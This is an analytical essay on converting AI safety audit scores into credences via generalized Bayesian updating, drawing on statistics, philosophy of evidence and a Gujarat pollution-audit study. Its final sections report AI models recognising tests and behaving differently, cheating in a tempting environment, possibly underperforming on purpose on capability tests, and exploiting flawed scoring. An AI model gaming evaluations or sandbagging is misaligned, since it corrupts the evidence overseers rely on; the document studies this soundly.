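SafeBayes favours learning rates that find the better hypothesis quickly, and it doesn't penalise overconfidence in that hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen describe a case with just two hypotheses, that an event has probability 0.2 or 0.8, when the true probability is 0.5. After 55 events in 100 trials, which is quite an ordinary result, Bayes' rule with equal starting weights gives odds of about a million to one in favour of 0.8. A learning rate of 0.1 would give a more sensible 4 to 1, but SafeBayes doesn't favour that rate, because the two hypotheses are equally bad and its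 expected total loss is therefore the same at every rate. If the true probability were 0.6, the expected total loss would be lowest at the highest rate.

Coverage has no obvious meaning for a single claim either, because H is true in every sample or false in every sample. To learn how often claims given a credence of 0.9 are true, the analyst would need past audits of many developers whose claims were later shown to be true or false.

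### Elicitation from a reference result

The remaining option is to set the rate by judgement. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, argue that anyone who uses a loss to update beliefs must, like any other Bayesian, be prepared to offer odds based on the result. For those odds to be meaningful, the person must weigh the loss against the prior. The most direct way is to decide how much a particular piece of evidence should change the odds.

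Bissiri and colleagues point out that one such judgement is enough. If a result with penalty difference D should multiply the odds of H by a factor K, then K = exp(−eta × D), and so

eta = −ln(K) / D

They use this approach to group 16 southern American states by how they voted in the 18 presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. The data are the Republican percentages, and the loss of a grouping is the sum of squared differences between each percentage and its group's average. To set the learning rate, they first use a standard statistical distribution to find a reduction in loss that a random division into three groups would reach only 1% of the time. They decide that a grouping with this reduction deserves odds of 100 to 1 over no grouping, so they set the rate to ln(100) divided by the reduction.

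This gives them a learning rate of 0.0036. If they instead require a reduction that a random division would reach only 0.1% of the time, they get 0.0012. They describe the rate as "quite stable" and use 0.0012.

However, tripling the learning rate cubes every Bayes factor, so odds of 100 to 1 become a million to 1. Bissiri and colleagues report considerable uncertainty about whether Virginia and North Carolina belong together. If the evidence favoured one answer by 3 to 1 at the lower rate, it would favour that answer by 27 to 1 at the higher rate.

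The first figure may also be a mistake. The total sum of squares is about 79,800, and their method then gives roughly 0.0018 and 0.0012. The ratio is only 1.5, but that still turns odds of 100 to 1 into 1,000 to 1.

In the audit example, a natural reference result is a spotless audit, for which D = −1, so the formula becomes eta = ln(K). If the analyst thinks that a spotless audit should triple the odds of H, eta is 1.10. A score of 0.2 then raises her credence from 0.7 to 0.819, compared with 0.886 when eta = 2. She can check whether eta = 2 is reasonable by asking herself if she believes that a spotless audit should multiply the odds by 7.4, as that value implies.

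If she is unsure about K, she can report the whole range of results. For example, if any K from 2 to 5 seems reasonable to her, eta lies between 0.69 and 1.61, and a score of 0.2 leads to a credence between 0.780 and 0.860. The reference result should be far from neutral, because the formula divides by D, which is small near neutral. An error of 50% in K changes eta by about 0.4 if the reference is a spotless audit, but by about 4 if it is a score of 0.45.

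She can use a second reference result to test the loss itself. Suppose she also thinks that the odds should be divided by 20 if the developer fails every check. That requires eta = 3.00, but the spotless audit required 1.10. No single rate satisfies both judgements, so she has to change the losses.

Bissiri and colleagues also suggest eliciting the rate by expressing the prior as a number of past observations. A credence of 0.7 corresponds to log-odds of 0.847. If the analyst feels that her initial confidence in H is equivalent to one spotless audit, eta is 0.847, and if it is equivalent to half of one, eta is 1.69. This works badly when the prior is near 0.5. An even prior may reflect complete ignorance or a lot of balanced evidence, but the formula gives a rate of zero in both cases.

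Elicitation needs no data, so it works for a single true-or-false claim and even a single audit. But it can't show that a spotless audit should triple the odds. Someone who thinks it should multiply them by only 1.2 would set eta at 0.18, and three audits of one developer would not settle which factor is right.

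## Turning an audit score into a bounded penalty on a safety claim

With the losses s and 1 − s, a score of 0.5 leaves the odds of H unchanged, and a spotless audit multiplies them by the same factor that a complete failure divides them by. No learning rate can therefore make a spotless audit triple the odds and a complete failure divide them by 20. To fix the losses, she has to decide which score should leave her credence unchanged.

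### The neutral score

An audit score changes the odds only if it gives H and not-H different losses. Suppose the analyst sets the loss for both hypotheses to s, the share of failed checks. Then D is zero for every score, and her credence stays at 0.7 even if the developer fails all 50 checks. To update, she has to specify how badly the score fits H and how badly it fits not-H. The score at which these two losses are equal is the neutral score.

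Here are three choices, all with eta = 2 and a starting credence of 0.7.

| Losses of H and not-H | D | Neutral score | Credence after s = 0 | After s = 0.2 | After s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and 1 − s | 2s − 1 | 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.886 | 0.240 |
| s and 0.1 | s − 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.740 | 0.656 | 0.278 |
| s and 0 | s | 0 | 0.700 | 0.610 | 0.240 |

Ten failed checks out of 50 support the claim in the first row and count against it in the other two. Changing eta can't remove this disagreement, because eta affects the size of a shift but not its direction.

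Under Bayes' rule, the neutral score is equally probable whether H is true or false. It can depend on the spread of scores as well as their averages. In the earlier normal model, where scores averaged 0.1 for true claims and 0.4 for false ones with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases, the neutral score was 0.25, and a score of 0.2 raised the credence to 0.913. But developers with true claims may have more similar scores than those with false claims. If the standard deviations are 0.05 for true claims and 0.2 for false ones, the neutral score drops to about 0.197, and a score of 0.2 lowers the credence to 0.676.

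An analyst without likelihoods can find a neutral score by deciding how far two reference results should move her odds. Let D = s − c, where c is the neutral score. If a spotless audit should triple her odds and a complete failure should divide them by 20, then eta × c = ln(3) and eta × (1 − c) = ln(20). Adding the two equations gives eta = ln(60), or 4.09, and so c = 0.268. A score of 0.2 now raises her credence to 0.755. She can test the result by asking whether 13 failures in 50 checks would leave her credence almost unchanged.

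### Why a clean audit must count in favour

The penalty in the last row of the table fails the sign test. If a bad report would lower the credence, a clean report has to raise it, though perhaps by very little. This holds even if, as some people would argue in the penalty's defence, audits can reveal faults but can't prove safety.

The size of the rise depends on how likely the bad report was. Suppose the analyst gives a bad report probability 0.1 and would lower her credence from 0.7 to 0.4 if she received one. Her present credence should equal the average of her possible later ones, so a clean report must take her to

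(0.7 − 0.1 × 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.733

By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that the auditor gives a bad report on 20% of developers with false claims and about 6% of those with true ones. The auditor therefore misses most problems, so a clean report is weak evidence, as the sceptic suspected. If the analyst instead gave the bad report probability 0.5 and kept the drop to 0.4, a clean report would have to make her certain of H. She would have to either accept a smaller drop or treat the audit as very powerful.

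### The effect of a bound

If both losses lie between 0 and 1, D lies between −1 and 1, so a single audit can move the log-odds by at most eta. In general, the limit is eta times the largest penalty difference. With eta = 2, one audit can multiply or divide the odds by at most 7.39, so a credence of 0.7 would stay between 0.240 and 0.945 after one audit.

This limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose a clerk enters the share of checks passed instead of the share failed, so that a spotless audit is recorded as s = 1. With the losses s and 1 − s, the credence falls to 0.240. Under Bayes' rule, with normally distributed scores averaging 0.1 under H and 0.4 under the alternative and a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls to about four in ten billion. The normal model doesn't account for entry errors, and although a score of 1 is very improbable under either hypothesis, it is far less probable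 under H.

A bribe can change the log-odds by more than the limit on a single report, because it replaces one report with another. If an honest auditor would have reported 0.8 and a bribed one reports 0, the shift changes from −1.2 to +2, a difference of 3.2. The greatest possible difference is 4, which corresponds to a factor of about 55 on the odds. One bribed auditor still can't outweigh nine honest ones who each report 0.8, because their reports together lower the log-odds by 10.8. But the bound doesn't protect against every auditor being lenient, because their errors accumulate.

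Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, ask how much a revision can change beliefs. They have also proposed a measure of that change, which Petersen (2008) explains in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*. The measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the revision multiplies the odds of any event against any other. For the exponential-weights update, this is eta times the gap between the largest and smallest losses, whatever the prior. So if an audit affects the analyst's other beliefs only through H, the same limit applies to them. For example, after a score of 0.2, the odds that the developer's insurer will have to pay a claim can change by a factor of at most 3.320.

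### Decisive counterexamples

Suppose the sealed list contains 200 attacks, the laboratory runs them all on 31 March, and one gets through. H is then false. But if the analyst treats the result as a score of 1/200, D is −0.99 and her credence in H rises from 0.7 to 0.944.

Giving H the largest penalty doesn't solve the problem, because her credence falls only to 0.240. It would take four such findings to bring it below 0.001. If she raised eta to about 7.75, one finding would be enough, but an ordinary audit score of 0.2 would then raise her credence to 0.996.

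Ordinary conditioning handles the case easily. A successful attack has probability zero if H is true, so the Bayes factor is zero and so is the new credence. The analyst can therefore update in two steps:

1. If the report contains a verified finding that is incompatible with H, set the credence in H to 0.
2. Otherwise, apply the bounded penalty.

This amounts to giving H an infinite loss only for the decisive findings. Bissiri and colleagues require only that the total used for rescaling be positive and finite, which it is as long as not-H has some weight and a finite loss. The procedure should also raise the credence in H to 1 if the laboratory runs the whole list and every attack fails, because H is then true.

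Few findings are decisive in this sense. An auditor who breaks through the safeguards in January has not refuted H, because the attack may not be on the list and the developer has until 31 March to fix the fault. Verification also matters, because no later report can raise a credence from zero. If the laboratory might be mistaken, the analyst should condition on the fact that it *reported* a successful attack. Suppose it would report one with probability 0.001 if H were true and almost certainly if H were false. Her credence falls from 0.7 to about 0.002, which is low enough to settle most decisions but can rise again if the laboratory withdraws its report.

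### Log loss and robust losses

Log loss needs no separate step for counterexamples, because it is infinite when an outcome assigned probability zero occurs. But it is also very sensitive to small nonzero probabilities, which people are bad at judging.

Suppose an audit has three possible results: clean, minor faults and severe faults. Under not-H, their probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Under H, a clean result has probability 0.8, and the analyst can't decide whether severe faults have probability one in a thousand or one in a million. Minor faults have the remaining probability. If the auditor finds severe faults, the analyst's credence in H under log loss falls from 0.7 to 0.012 with the first figure and to 0.000012 with the second.

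Jewson and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a general problem with Bayesian inference when every model is wrong. Bayes' rule then favours the model closest to the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence heavily penalises errors in the tails of the distribution, so a model with poor tails can end up describing the bulk of the data badly. They would keep the model but let the statistician choose another divergence. This means giving up log loss, the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability given to the result that occurred.

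One of the alternatives they discuss is the density power divergence, which has an adjustable parameter. With the parameter set to 1, the loss of hypothesis h after result x is

½ × (sum over all results y of P(y | h)²) − P(x | h)

Apart from a constant, this is half the Brier score. In the example, with eta = 1, severe faults lower the credence to about 0.62 whether their probability under H is one in a thousand or one in a million. The analyst no longer has to choose between the two figures, but severe faults are now fairly weak evidence.

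Another alternative is an update by Hooker and Vidyashankar that uses the squared Hellinger divergence. Let g be the observed frequencies and f the probabilities under a hypothesis. The divergence is

1 − sum over x of √(g(x) × f(x))

and can never exceed 1. Their loss is this divergence times the number of observations. In the laboratory's test, 199 attacks out of 200 failed, and H gives failure probability 1. The divergence is 1 − √0.995, or 0.0025, and multiplying by 200 gives a loss of 0.50. A rival hypothesis that each attack succeeds with probability 0.005 fits the frequencies exactly and has a loss of zero. If that rival stands for not-H, the credence in H falls from 0.7 to 0.586, although the laboratory has just watched H fail. Running more attacks makes no difference: with one success in any large number of trials, the loss stays close to 0.5.

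Robust losses are useful when an occasional odd observation is probably irrelevant to the question, but for a claim about *every* attack, it may be the only observation that matters. This is a strong reason to keep decisive findings out of the score and use the bounded penalty only for general audit results.

### Jeffrey, Pearl and Field

Philosophers and computer scientists have long studied evidence that falls short of certainty. In Jeffrey's rule, as in the example of the distant figure, experience sets new credences e1, e2 and so on for some categories E1, E2 and so on. The new credence in any proposition A is then

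sum over i of ei × P(A | Ei)

In Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence, the person instead states how much more probable the experience would be under one category than under another, and then applies Bayes' rule.

Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, compares Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method using a medical test. A disease affects 1% of people, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives the patient a 12% probability of having the disease, and Pearl's method gives 3%.

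The gap comes from two readings of "80% sure". Before anyone looked, the probability of a positive result was about 6%. Jeffrey's rule makes 80% the final credence in a positive result, which means the glimpse multiplied the odds by about 64. Pearl's method treats the glimpse as four times as probable if the result is positive as if it is negative, which raises the credence only to about 20%. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule for corrections to a new state of affairs and Pearl's method for additional evidence, but admits that this guidance is vague.

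The same question arises when an auditor says she is "80% confident" in H. Under Jeffrey's rule, the analyst adopts a credence of 0.8 whatever her prior, which is reasonable if the auditor knows everything the analyst knows and more. Under Pearl's method, the analyst multiplies her prior odds by 4, so a prior of 0.7 becomes 0.903. This is reasonable if the auditor's confidence reflects only what the audit found.

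The exponential-weights update works like Pearl's method and can't express deference. A given score shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount in the same direction, whereas deferring to 0.8 would raise a credence of 0.7 and lower one of 0.9. Petersen recounts an example by Frank Döring that shows how natural deference can be. Two people see a shirt that looks bluish-green under a neon light. The one who was nearly sure it was blue should become less confident, and the one who doubted it should become more confident.

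But a final credence can be a misleading input. In an example from Brian Skyrms that Petersen also discusses, someone glimpses a crow in the dark and ends up with a low credence that it is black. Jeffrey's rule then seems to count the glimpse as evidence against the hypothesis that all crows are black. Marc Lange replies that the crow looked much as any dark object would, so the glimpse should hardly change the odds. Similarly, an auditor who spends two hours at a developer's office and leaves with little confidence in its safeguards may have found no evidence against them. If so, the penalty difference for the visit should be close to zero.

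Hartry Field's rule, published in 1978, is closer still. It multiplies the credence in each category by exp(alpha), where alpha is an input for that category, and rescales the results. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, defines exp(alpha) as a geometric mean of Bayes factors, one for the category against each category in the list, including itself. In the exponential-weights update, the Bayes factor for hypothesis h against hypothesis k is exp(−eta × (l(h) − l(k))). Taking the geometric mean over all k gives

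alpha(h) = −eta × (l(h) − average loss)

where the average gives every hypothesis equal weight. The exponential-weights update is therefore Field's rule with a particular choice of input, for any finite number of hypotheses. With only two, alpha is −eta × D / 2 for H and the opposite for not-H, so the odds are multiplied by exp(2 × alpha). For a score of 0.2 and eta = 2, alpha is 0.6 for H. The difference lies in where the input comes from. Field took alpha to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, while the analyst calculates it from a loss that she has written down.

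Field's rule also clarifies what it means for two people to learn the same thing. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argues that identical learning means identical Bayes factors, not identical final credences. A score of 0.2 takes one analyst from 0.7 to 0.886 and another from 0.4 to 0.689, but both multiply their odds by 3.320. Rudolf Carnap had made the related point, in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, that a final credence reflects old evidence as well as new, so it can't represent the new evidence alone.

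Jeffrey later tried to represent it by the ratio of new credence to old, which looks simpler than a ratio of odds. Wagner shows that carrying such ratios over to a different prior can produce credences that sum to more than 1. In the audit, for example, the credence rises from 0.7 to 0.886, a ratio of 1.265. Applying that ratio to a credence of 0.9 would give 1.139.

### Garber's objection and repeated audits

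Daniel Garber objected to Field's rule in 1980. If a glimpse has a positive alpha for some category, repeating it drives the credence in that category towards 1, although the observer learns nothing from the later glimpses. According to Wagner, this objection led philosophers to ignore Field's formula.

Double counting repeated audits is the same problem. If five auditors run the same 50 checks and each finds the same 10 failures, adding their losses raises the credence from 0.7 to 0.9989. Bounding each penalty doesn't prevent this, because the bound limits the effect of one audit, not the total.

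Wagner's answer to Garber, which Petersen quotes, is that we learn nothing new from repeated glances, so every Bayes factor after the first is 1. This works if the repeats are exact, but auditors can grade the same checks differently. If one auditor reports 0.2 and another 0.4, counting only the first report gives a credence of 0.886 or 0.777, depending on which arrives first.

Pooling the shared checks avoids this. Scores of 0.2 and 0.4 become a single score of 0.3, and the credence is 0.839 in either order. Dividing the learning rate by the number of reports also avoids it, and gives a credence of 0.886 for five scores of 0.2. The two methods always agree when D is a straight-line function of the score. They can differ when D is curved, and pooling is then better because it treats the reports as measurements of the same thing.

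Audits often overlap only in part. Let rho be the correlation between the scores of two audits of the same developer, among developers whose claims are all true or all false. If scores in each group are normal with equal variances, and every pair of audits has the same correlation, Bayes' rule divides the log Bayes factor from each of n audits by 1 + (n − 1) × rho. Dividing eta by the same number gives these results for five scores of 0.2:

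| Correlation | Rate per audit | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.886 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of audits counts for no more than two independent ones, so scores of 0.2 can never take the credence above 0.963. Each new audit changes the divisor, so the analyst has to recalculate from 0.7 each time. She will rarely know the correlation exactly, but she can ask how many checks, staff and test sets the auditors shared.

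### Selective publication

Suppose a developer commissions five independent audits and publishes only the best score, which is 0.2. The penalty depends only on the score, so the credence rises from 0.7 to 0.886, as it would after a single audit with that score. A likelihood can account for the fact that the published score was the best of five.

Suppose an audit can give only two scores, 0.2 and 0.6. It gives 0.2 with probability 0.8 if H is true and probability 0.3 if H is false, so a score of 0.2 from a single audit multiplies the odds on H by 0.8 / 0.3, or 2.67. But the best of five audits is 0.2 unless all five give 0.6. The probability that the best score is 0.2 is therefore 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997 if H is true and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 if H is false, which gives a Bayes factor of only 1.20.

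| Published score | Bounded penalty, eta = 2 | Bayes' rule, one audit | Bayes' rule, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.886 | 0.862 | 0.737 |
| 0.6 | 0.610 | 0.400 | 0.004 |

Selection makes a good score much weaker evidence and a bad score much stronger evidence. A developer with no good score among five almost certainly has a false claim, but the penalty lowers the credence only to 0.610. Selection also lets 83% of developers with false claims publish a score of 0.2, and the penalty then puts the analyst's credence at 0.886.

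If she doesn't know whether the developer selected its score, she can average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that there was one audit or that she is seeing the best of five, whether or not H is true. A published 0.2 then has probability 0.900 under H and 0.566 under not-H, and her credence rises to 0.788. If she suspects that developers with false claims are more likely to select, say 80% of them compared with 20% of developers with true claims, her credence rises only to 0.730. That is lower than if she knew the score was the best of five, because selection is now evidence that the claim is false.

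The problem is worse if the developer keeps commissioning audits until one gives 0.2. The developer will eventually get that score whether or not the claim is true, so the Bayes factor for the published score is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.7, but the penalty still raises it to 0.886.

She could write a separate loss for "the best of five audits", but she can't derive it from the loss for one audit. She would need to know how often good scores occur under H and under not-H, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary. Getting the missing scores is better. If the other four were all 0.6, Bayes' rule with the same probabilities gives a credence of 0.040. A developer that refuses to release the scores can at least announce each audit before it begins, so that outsiders can count how many results it has withheld.

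## How much audit scores reveal about AI developers' safety claims

So far the analyst has guessed how often developers do well in audits when their safety claims are true and when they are false. Evidence about real audits can improve these guesses, although the best evidence comes from outside AI.

### What developers claim

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

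Both claims are harder to settle than H. Suppose "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, and the alternative is 5%. A year without a catastrophe then has a Bayes factor of 0.999 / 0.95 = 1.05, which raises a credence of 0.7 to only 0.710. The claim about Sol is more testable, but OpenAI defined the threshold and decided which side of it the model was on. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". No result could refute that until people agreed on how much risk is acceptable.

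### Outside scores and reviews

An outside audit score can measure how a model behaves, what procedures its developer follows, or how much the developer discloses. Only tests of behaviour provide direct evidence about H, because H concerns whether safeguards block attacks.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, mixes all three. Its expert panel grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Ten indicators concern information sharing, and twelve concern safety frameworks, governance and plans for existential safety. Six concern risk assessment, and nine concern current harms, the domain closest to how models behave. Anthropic came first in the July 2026 edition with a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

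Suppose the analyst still converts Anthropic's grades into audit scores, so that an A+ (4.3 points) becomes 0 and an F becomes 1. With losses s and 1 − s, eta = 2 and a starting credence of 0.7, she gets these results.

| Part of the index | Anthropic's grade | Score s | New credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0.23 | 0.872 |
| Overall | C+ (2.66 points) | 0.38 | 0.789 |
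| Risk assessment | C+ | 0.47 | 0.728 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 0.70 | 0.514 |

Changing the domain moves her credence from 0.514 to 0.872, and none of the grades is based on attacking the safeguards that H describes. Developers can also change their procedures after the panel grades them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

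*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the criteria had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each (Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026). The index measures only disclosure, so a developer could get a high score by publishing thorough evidence that its safeguards fail. Disclosure helps the analyst mainly by giving her other evidence to examine.

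METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews developers' arguments for their safety claims. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence about Opus 4.6 generally clear but asked for more analysis in places. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

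These reviews address the claim more directly than either index does, but a claim can be true even if the argument for it is poor. To calculate a Bayes factor from METR's verdict, the analyst would need to know how often METR accepts arguments for false claims. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

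The security company Gray Swan tests behaviour directly, including by hiding malicious instructions in material that a model has to process. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test. Attacks succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. Even the best result is poor evidence that a model resists every attack. If each of 200 items on a sealed list had an independent 2.3% chance of succeeding, all 200 would fail only about 1% of the time.

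Legal duties don't necessarily produce a score of this kind. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to state how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but lets the providers do the testing themselves. Even a compulsory audit would measure only procedures if the auditor only checked whether a developer had followed its own framework.

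### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Checking how reliable a passing audit is requires comparing auditors' reports with the truth. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

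The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system with four features:

1. The researchers chose the auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

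Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, by independent measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, by the auditor's report | 84.5% | 66.9% |
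| Highest possible Bayes factor of a pass | 1.54 | 7.1 |
| Credence after that pass, starting from 0.7 | 0.782 | 0.943 |

The first two rows follow from the study's regression estimates, which give the overall shares but not how auditors reported the readings that were truly within the limit. These shares give only an upper bound on the Bayes factor. Suppose auditors under the old system passed every reading that was within the limit. The other 28.8 percentage points of passes must then have come from the 44.3% of readings that were over the limit, so auditors passed 28.8 / 44.3, or 65%, of the violations, and a pass had a Bayes factor of 1 / 0.65 = 1.54. If they failed some readings that were within the limit, they must have passed more violations to reach the overall pass rate of 84.5%, and the Bayes factor was lower.

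The same calculation for the reformed system gives 5.4 / 38.5, or 14% of violations passed, and an upper limit of 7.1. This upper limit is less certain than the old system's, because the excess of 5.4 points has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The data are also consistent with a limit of 3.3 or one far above 7.1, whereas the range for the old system is only about 1.3 to 1.8.

Under the old system, a passing audit for fine particles from boiler chimneys was almost no evidence that a plant met the limit. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit when only 41% were, so a pass multiplied the odds that a plant had complied by at most 1.13. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found just 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one that passes without looking remarkable, so a score that barely passes a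 known threshold deserves suspicion.

The problem was mostly incentives. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Average pollution at the reformed plants also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations.

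The learning rate can be compared with these results. With the losses s and 1 − s and eta = 2, a pass in a pass/fail audit multiplies the odds by 7.39, slightly more than the estimated upper limit for the reformed auditors. To match the upper limit for the old system, eta would have to be ln(1.54), or 0.43. Auditors under the old system rarely reported a failure, so a failure was probably strong evidence of a violation, but the shares alone aren't enough to determine how strong.

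The Gujarat auditors also had an easier question than an AI auditor has. They measured pollution, and the law set a limit on pollution. An auditor of a developer's practices measures something that is only related to H. Suppose 90% of developers with true claims have good practices, compared with 50% of those with false claims, and that the auditor always passes good practices. If she also passes 65% of bad ones, as under the old system, then

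P(pass | H) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.965

P(pass | not-H) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825

The Bayes factor is 1.17, and a pass raises the credence from 0.7 to 0.732. If the auditor passes only 14% of bad practices, as under the reformed system, the Bayes factor is 1.60 and the credence rises to 0.789. Even a perfect auditor could not achieve a Bayes factor above 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, because honest auditing cannot make up for measuring the wrong thing.

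AI developers still have much of the control over audits that Gujarat's factories had. METR could review Anthropic's unredacted reports because Anthropic shared them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. However, METR's May verdict went against the developer that had given it access, whereas Gujarat's auditors seldom went against the factories they audited. The Bayes factors from Gujarat can't be applied directly to AI, but they show that an audit's value can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

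### Tests that models recognise

Even an honest auditor can get the wrong score if a model behaves differently when tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable real work, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. All six respected them less often in the test, although one would expect models to behave better there. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

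In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But success depended less on recognising a test than on what the model took its purpose to be. The success rate was 61.3% when a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it treated the warning as an attack. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the right or the wrong purpose changed success rates substantially in opposite directions.

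The test and real cases matched only approximately, and six models are a small sample. If the gap is real, it is large enough to matter for the audit update. With the losses s and 1 − s and eta = 2, raising the failure rate by 10.2 percentage points divides the odds of H by 1.5, and raising it by 37.4 points divides them by 4.5.

Recognising a test can also make a model look safer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. With the audit losses, the drop from 34% to 7% would nearly triple the odds of H. The result is tentative because peralice did the work in a couple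 of days and compared the models in only one environment.

The analyst can't correct for models recognising tests by moving every score in the same direction. She also can't assume that the error will stay the same. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American ones within months.

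A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities supports the claim that a model lacks them, but a model can also score low by underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges this and says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers realise, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If a model with the dangerous ability would hide it 40% of the time, a low score could never have a Bayes factor above 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 in favour of the model lacking the ability, however many tasks the test contained.

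A test can also be faulty. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task with known scoring flaws, the model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured. A good result on such a task may show skill at exploiting the scoring rather than skill at the task.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better in Hsu and Arnesen's test also tended to do better in real use. Test scores can therefore be too high or too low and still rank models in roughly the right order. If the error is stable, it can be corrected using past cases.

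### Estimating the learning rate from past claims

Suppose the analyst has a file of past claims, each with an audit score and a known outcome, true or false. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log-odds:

log-odds that a claim is true = a + b × D

where D is the penalty difference and the computer picks the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The exponential-weights update also moves the log-odds along a straight line in D, with slope −eta, so −b is an estimate of eta. A positive b would mean that bad scores go with true claims, and no positive learning rate could represent that.

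The intercept a needs a correction, because it partly reflects how many claims in the file were true:

a = ln(number true / number false) + c

Here c is the log Bayes factor of a result with D = 0. Subtracting the first term gives

log Bayes factor = c + b × D

For example, suppose the file contains 160 true claims and 40 false ones, and the regression gives a = −0.489 and b = −3.75. Subtracting the correction, ln(160/40) = 1.386, from a gives c = −1.875. The estimated learning rate is 3.75. The log Bayes factor is zero at D = −0.5, so the estimated neutral score is 0.25. A score of 0.2 gives a log Bayes factor of −1.875 + 3.75 × 0.6 = 0.375, which raises the credence from 0.7 to 0.772.

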